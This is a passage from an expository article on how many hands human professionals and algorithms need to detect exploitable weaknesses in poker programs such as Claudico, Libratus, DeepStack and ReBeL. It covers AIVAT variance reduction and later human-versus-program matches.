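For an edge of 100 mbb/g, or 0.1 big blinds, this gives (1.96 × 25 / 0.1)², or about 240,000 hands. For an edge of 20 mbb/g it gives 6 million. At the 1,500 hands a day that each professional played in 2017, one player would need 160 days to detect the larger edge and 11 years to detect the smaller one. The player would still have only a 50% chance of a significant result, because the score is as likely to fall below the true edge as above it. An 80% chance requires about twice as many hands.

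A leak that arises in one hand in fifty is easier to confirm if the player knows which hands to count, because the player can then ignore the other 98%, which add only noise. Suppose exploiting it earns 5 big blinds each time, or 100 mbb/g over all hands. The formula then requires (1.96 × 25 / 5)², or 96 examples, which take about 4,800 hands to collect. If exploiting it earns 1 big blind each time, or 20 mbb/g overall, the player needs 2,401 examples, which take about 120,000 hands, the length of the whole Libratus match.

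These figures assume the player already knows what the situation would earn without the exploit. A player who doesn't must try both lines of play and compare them, which takes four times as many examples, or about 19,000 hands for the larger leak and 480,000 for the smaller one. Leaks in big pots take even longer to find because the results vary more, and doubling the standard deviation quadruples the number of hands needed.

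A player who tests many ideas needs even stronger evidence for each one. If a player tries twenty lines that only break even, there is a 40% chance that at least one will look significantly profitable. Requiring a result 3.02 standard errors above zero, instead of 1.96, cuts that chance to about 2.5% but takes 2.4 times as many hands.

A player can sometimes find a leak faster by counting the program's actions than by tracking winnings. Suppose the program folds to a pot-sized river bet 60% of the time when it should fold 50%. A player needs about 92 bets to confirm the difference by counting folds. Confirming it from the profit on bluffs takes 92 bluffs, or about 276 bets in all, because a balanced player betting that size makes only one bluff for every two bets with strong hands. The player can also count folds when the cards stay hidden.

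### Removing luck from the score

Both Pittsburgh matches used mirrored cards to reduce the effect of luck, but *Search in Imperfect Information Games* describes the improvement as modest, partly because each pair of hands counts as only one measurement.

Burch and colleagues developed a stronger method, AIVAT (action-informed value assessment tool), which DeepStack's builders used to score their matches. It adjusts the result of each hand in three ways:

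1. It corrects for the luck of the cards, using an estimate of what each player's position is worth.
2. It makes the same correction for the program's own random choices, such as when it happens to pick a bluff that the opponent calls.
3. It averages over all the hands the program could have held, weighted by how likely it was to play each one that way. The opponent could not see the program's cards, so they would have acted the same against any of them.

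Suppose a player and the program are each all in for 20,000 chips on the turn, and the player has a 75% chance of winning. The player's average profit is 10,000 chips, but the result is either a gain or a loss of 20,000. The correction added to that result is the estimated value of the position averaged over all possible river cards, minus the estimated value after the card that came. With perfect estimates, the adjusted result is 10,000 whether the player wins or loses.

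The estimates need not be right. Suppose they are 16,000 for a win and −16,000 for a loss, which average 8,000 over the river cards. A win then scores 20,000 + 8,000 − 16,000 = 12,000, and a loss scores −20,000 + 8,000 + 16,000 = 4,000. Three-quarters of 12,000 plus a quarter of 4,000 is still 10,000, so the score is still correct on average but varies much less. Burch and colleagues prove that the score is correct on average for any estimates. Better estimates only reduce the noise further, and no player can raise their score by adapting to the method.

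With estimates from a crude strategy, AIVAT cut the standard deviation from 26 to 8.1 big blinds, while correcting only for the cards cut it to 21.3. With DeepStack's own estimates, Burch and colleagues report an 85% cut, so the same precision takes 44 times fewer hands. The published margins of error for the whole DeepStack match were 220 mbb/g before the adjustment and 40 after, which implies a slightly smaller cut of 82% and about 30 times fewer hands.

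| Scoring method | Standard deviation per hand (big blinds) | Hands to confirm 100 mbb/g | Hands to confirm 20 mbb/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips won | 25 | 240,000 | 6 million |
| Mirrored cards, as in Pittsburgh | 14 | 75,000 | 1.9 million |
| AIVAT with crude estimates | 8 | 25,000 | 610,000 |
| AIVAT with an 85% cut | 3.75 | 5,400 | 135,000 |

The second row comes from the final margins of the two Pittsburgh matches, so it also reflects how those particular players and programs bet.

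AIVAT is a tool for organisers, because it requires the program's action probabilities. Players could use it in their search only if the builders gave them adjusted scores each night, and those scores would reveal part of the strategy. For example, the adjusted result of calling a river bet depends on how often the program bluffs there, which is what a player wants to know.

### What the player sees and what the algorithm sees

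Local best response, the algorithm that Lisý and Bowling used on competition programs, is given the program's probability of taking each action with each possible hand. A professional has to estimate these probabilities from examples of its play.

| | Local best response | Professional |
|---|---|---|
| How the program plays a given hand | Exact probabilities | Estimates from past hands |
| What the program holds now | Exact probability of each pair of cards | A judgement based on the betting |
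| How the program answers a new bet size | Can look it up before betting | Has to make the bet |
| Planning | One action ahead | The whole hand, and the next day's play |

Professionals have the advantage in the last row because they can call on the flop to set up a bluff two rounds later, which the algorithm never does.

Players can also get more information than a normal game gives them. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Brown says that a poker player sees perhaps a third of an opponent's hands. He recalls that the professionals who faced Libratus had a log of all its hands and still lost, which surprised many people. Polk and Ganzfried went through Claudico's log files only after the 2015 match.

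A log still shows only the action taken in each hand, not the probabilities behind it. A team could estimate those probabilities fairly well before the flop, since there are only 169 types of starting hand when suits are treated as interchangeable. The four professionals played about 6,000 hands a day in 2017, so Libratus was dealt each type about 35 times a day on average, half of them as dealer. Estimating how often it raises as dealer with one type to within 10 percentage points takes about 96 examples, or five to six days of logs.

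The same approach fails on the river, where there are 2.4 billion possible hands. The whole match had 120,000 hands, and most of them ended before the river. The players could learn about river play only by grouping similar hands together, the shortcut that caused many of the programs' own errors.

Much of game theory assumes that the opponent knows the strategy. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) cites the argument that an adversary would eventually learn it through repeated play. In no-limit hold'em, that can take millions of hands, so a strategy may have a leak for years without any human opponent learning enough to use it.

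The algorithm takes days instead. Lisý and Bowling report that a batch of 1,000 hands with 56 bet sizes took up to eight hours, and that they ran 10 to 20 batches at once on a 24-core machine. At that speed, one machine would need at most a little over three days to test 100,000 hands.

### Finding leaks without large samples

Some mistakes are obvious from a single hand. Anyone who saw Claudico's cards could tell that folding king-ten with three-quarters of its stack in the pot was wrong, no matter how the hand would have ended.

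Making the mistake happen again is harder. Claudico misread that raise only about 3% of the time, so a player who repeated it twenty times would have a 54% chance of never seeing the error. The player would need about 100 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. Someone who did not know about the random rounding could easily conclude that the first fold was a fluke.

Knowing how programs are built can shorten this search. Ganzfried and Sandholm had published Claudico's rounding rule in 2013, and Lisý and Bowling note that programs of this kind almost always include a pot-sized bet and an all-in bet in their lists of bet sizes. A player who knows this can expect gaps between those sizes and test a few bets there instead of dozens of unrelated ideas. This knowledge can go out of date, as it partly did with Libratus, which rounded bets only in the first two rounds.

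Players can also reason from their own cards without first counting hundreds of bluffs, as Les did when he caught Claudico bluffing. He still had to judge how often Claudico bluffed, but a rough estimate can be enough when a player's cards shift the odds a lot.

A professional's sense of what looks wrong is less dependable. Brown says in *AI Finds A Way* that top players long ignored very large all-in bets because they associated such bets with bad players, who made them for no reason. But Claudico's large bets were probably profitable.

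### Why did the professionals win 92 when algorithms win thousands?

The professionals won 92 mbb/g from Claudico, while local best response won more than 3,180 from each of the four competition programs that Lisý and Bowling tested. The ratio of these figures, about 3%, does not measure the share of Claudico's weakness that the players found. Claudico was not among the tested programs, and its river solver may have made it harder to exploit. The algorithm also had full access to strategies that stayed fixed, whereas Claudico's builders changed the program during the match. The 92 mbb/g is also a net result, reduced by the players' mistakes and any losses on ideas that failed.

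The gap is too large to be luck. An edge of 3,180 mbb/g exceeds the margin of error after about 240 hands, less than a third of one session. Even 407 mbb/g, the algorithm's smallest win when it could only fold or call, would exceed it after about 14,500 hands. Each professional played 20,000, so the players would have noticed a strategy that strong if they had come across it.

The professionals probably never found a large leak because the algorithm's decisions depend on exact probabilities for every hand the program might hold. A person who knows those probabilities only roughly will often call or bet in the wrong place, and in large pots a few such errors can cost more than the leak is worth. Luck makes small leaks hard to confirm, but a large one can stay hidden because nobody at the table can work out the right reply.

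### Later matches against humans

Three more no-limit programs have played experienced humans under conditions that their builders or reporters described. The table uses 95% margins of error.

| Program | Opponents | Hands | Program's win rate (mbb/g) | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepStack, late 2016 | 33 professionals | 44,852 | 486 ± 40 | 8,750 Canadian dollars for the top three |
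| Lengpudashi, April 2017 | A team of six | 36,000 | Won clearly | $290,000, winner takes all |
| ReBeL, published 2020 | Dong Kim | 7,500 | 165 ± 135 | $0.75 to $2 a hand |

#### DeepStack's professionals

The International Federation of Poker helped recruit self-described professionals from 17 countries to play against DeepStack. Moravčík and colleagues asked each to play 3,000 hands online within four weeks, at up to four tables at once. Eleven finished. After the results were adjusted for luck, DeepStack was ahead of all eleven, and its lead was statistically significant against ten.

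Individual players' results show how misleading chip counts would have been in a search for leaks. Three of the eleven finished ahead in chips. Martin Sturc was 515 mbb/g up, but his AIVAT estimate was a loss of 70 ± 119. Dmitry Lesnoy was 87 up, which would have encouraged him to keep playing the same way, but his AIVAT estimate was a loss of 411 ± 138.

Three thousand hands is also too few for a player to search for leaks. An edge must be about 900 mbb/g to stand out in the chip count, and a situation that comes up once in fifty hands occurs only about 60 times. At an average of about 45 seconds a hand, the match took about 37 hours at one table, or half that at two.

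The prizes gave most players little reason for extra study. Only the top three finishers won money, and they could do so by losing less than the others. The players who stopped early were losing about 740 mbb/g on average, compared with 394 for those who finished, so many of them may have seen no point in continuing.

In other respects DeepStack was a good target. Its strategy was fixed, so an error a player found in the first week would still have been there in the fourth. Moravčík and colleagues also published every hand, which gives anyone looking for patterns more time than the players had.

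DeepStack also played humans in 28 freezeouts, matches that continue until one side has all the chips, and each side won 14. Burch and colleagues applied AIVAT to the same matches and estimated DeepStack's chance of winning one at 59%, with a margin of 1.8 points. A player could not have detected this advantage from the score alone.

#### Lengpudashi in China

Lengpudashi, a version of Libratus, played a five-day exhibition on the Chinese island of Hainan. Before the event, Spice described its opponents as six top Chinese players. Their leader, Alan Du, was a venture capitalist and amateur player who had won a World Series of Poker title in 2016. Engadget (2017) described the rest of the team as engineers, computer scientists and investors, and MIT Technology Review (2017) called them poker-playing AI researchers.

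Engadget reports that the team applied what it knew about machine learning instead of relying on pure poker skill, and lost by a wide margin. The loss is weak evidence that technical knowledge can't replace long experience, because the team had only four nights between sessions to study and faced an upgraded version of a program that had just beaten four specialists.

The prize gave the Hainan team a better reason to search for leaks than the Pittsburgh players had, since the Pittsburgh prize pool was the same whether the players won or lost. In Hainan the whole $290,000 went to the winner, so a team that expected to lose with normal play risked nothing by trying extreme strategies. Carnegie Mellon University reported that the prize went to Sandholm's company, Strategic Machine.

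Pempus reported that Sandholm said the event was an exhibition with too few hands for a scientific experiment. If luck affected the score as much as it had in Pittsburgh, the margin of error over 36,000 hands was about 145 mbb/g, almost exactly the margin by which Libratus beat the professionals that January. The team could therefore have found a real leak worth 100 mbb/g and been unable to confirm it from the total score.

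#### ReBeL and Dong Kim

ReBeL, a program from Facebook's AI research group, learned by playing itself and computed its strategy during play. It played Kim, who had lost the least of the four professionals against Libratus. Brown and colleagues report that ReBeL won 165 mbb/g over 7,500 hands after the AIVAT adjustment, with an uncertainty of 69 (one standard deviation), so the true edge could be anywhere from about 30 to 300.

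Kim had fewer ways to find leaks than he had in Pittsburgh. He played at home on his own schedule, at up to four tables at once, with no teammates to compare notes with. The researchers did not tell him his precise score. They paid him between $0.75 and $2 a hand, so playing better could have earned him at most about $9,400 more over the whole match.

ReBeL also lacked the weakness that Kim had attacked in earlier programs. When an opponent bet an unlisted size, ReBeL added that size to the game it was solving instead of rounding it to a listed one. Kim's best source of ideas from 2015 and 2017 was therefore probably of little use against ReBeL.

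ReBeL beat Baby Tartanian8 by only 9 mbb/g, although Lisý and Bowling expected that program to be highly exploitable. Its estimated margin over Kim was far larger, though the uncertainty is too wide to say by how much. Unlike Baby Tartanian8, Kim could adapt, but adapting helps only if the player finds something to exploit before the match ends.

### Open tests and other uses of poker programs

Since 2020, researchers have also opened strong programs to outside challengers, mainly other programs. In *OpenHoldem*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) released four no-limit programs and an online platform for playing against them. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) offers a commercial program, GTO Wizard AI, as a standard opponent through a public interface, with the same blinds and stacks as the Pittsburgh matches. In 2022, GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 194 ± 41 mbb/g over 150,000 hands.

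These platforms suit a long search better than a casino match does, because a program can keep playing one opponent without getting tired. But a challenger that merely plays well will not find most leaks. GTO Wizard AI beat Slumbot by 194 mbb/g, which is a wide margin between strong programs, yet local best response had won about twenty times as much from an earlier version of Slumbot.

Other programs play people who have almost no chance to study them. *Playing the Player* (2025) describes Patrick, a program that tries to exploit human mistakes instead of approximating equilibrium. Patrick made a profit over 64,267 hands of online poker against 7,159 players, an average of nine hands each. Exploitative play creates leaks too, which nobody can identify in nine hands.

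Professionals now also use programs to prepare for matches against one another. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* reports that Polk used Supremus, a program based on DeepStack's method, to work out strategies for his heads-up match against Daniel Negreanu, which he won by about $1.2 million in 2021. Polk could look up what Supremus would do in a given situation, which he couldn't do with Claudico when he and his teammates were writing down its surprising moves.
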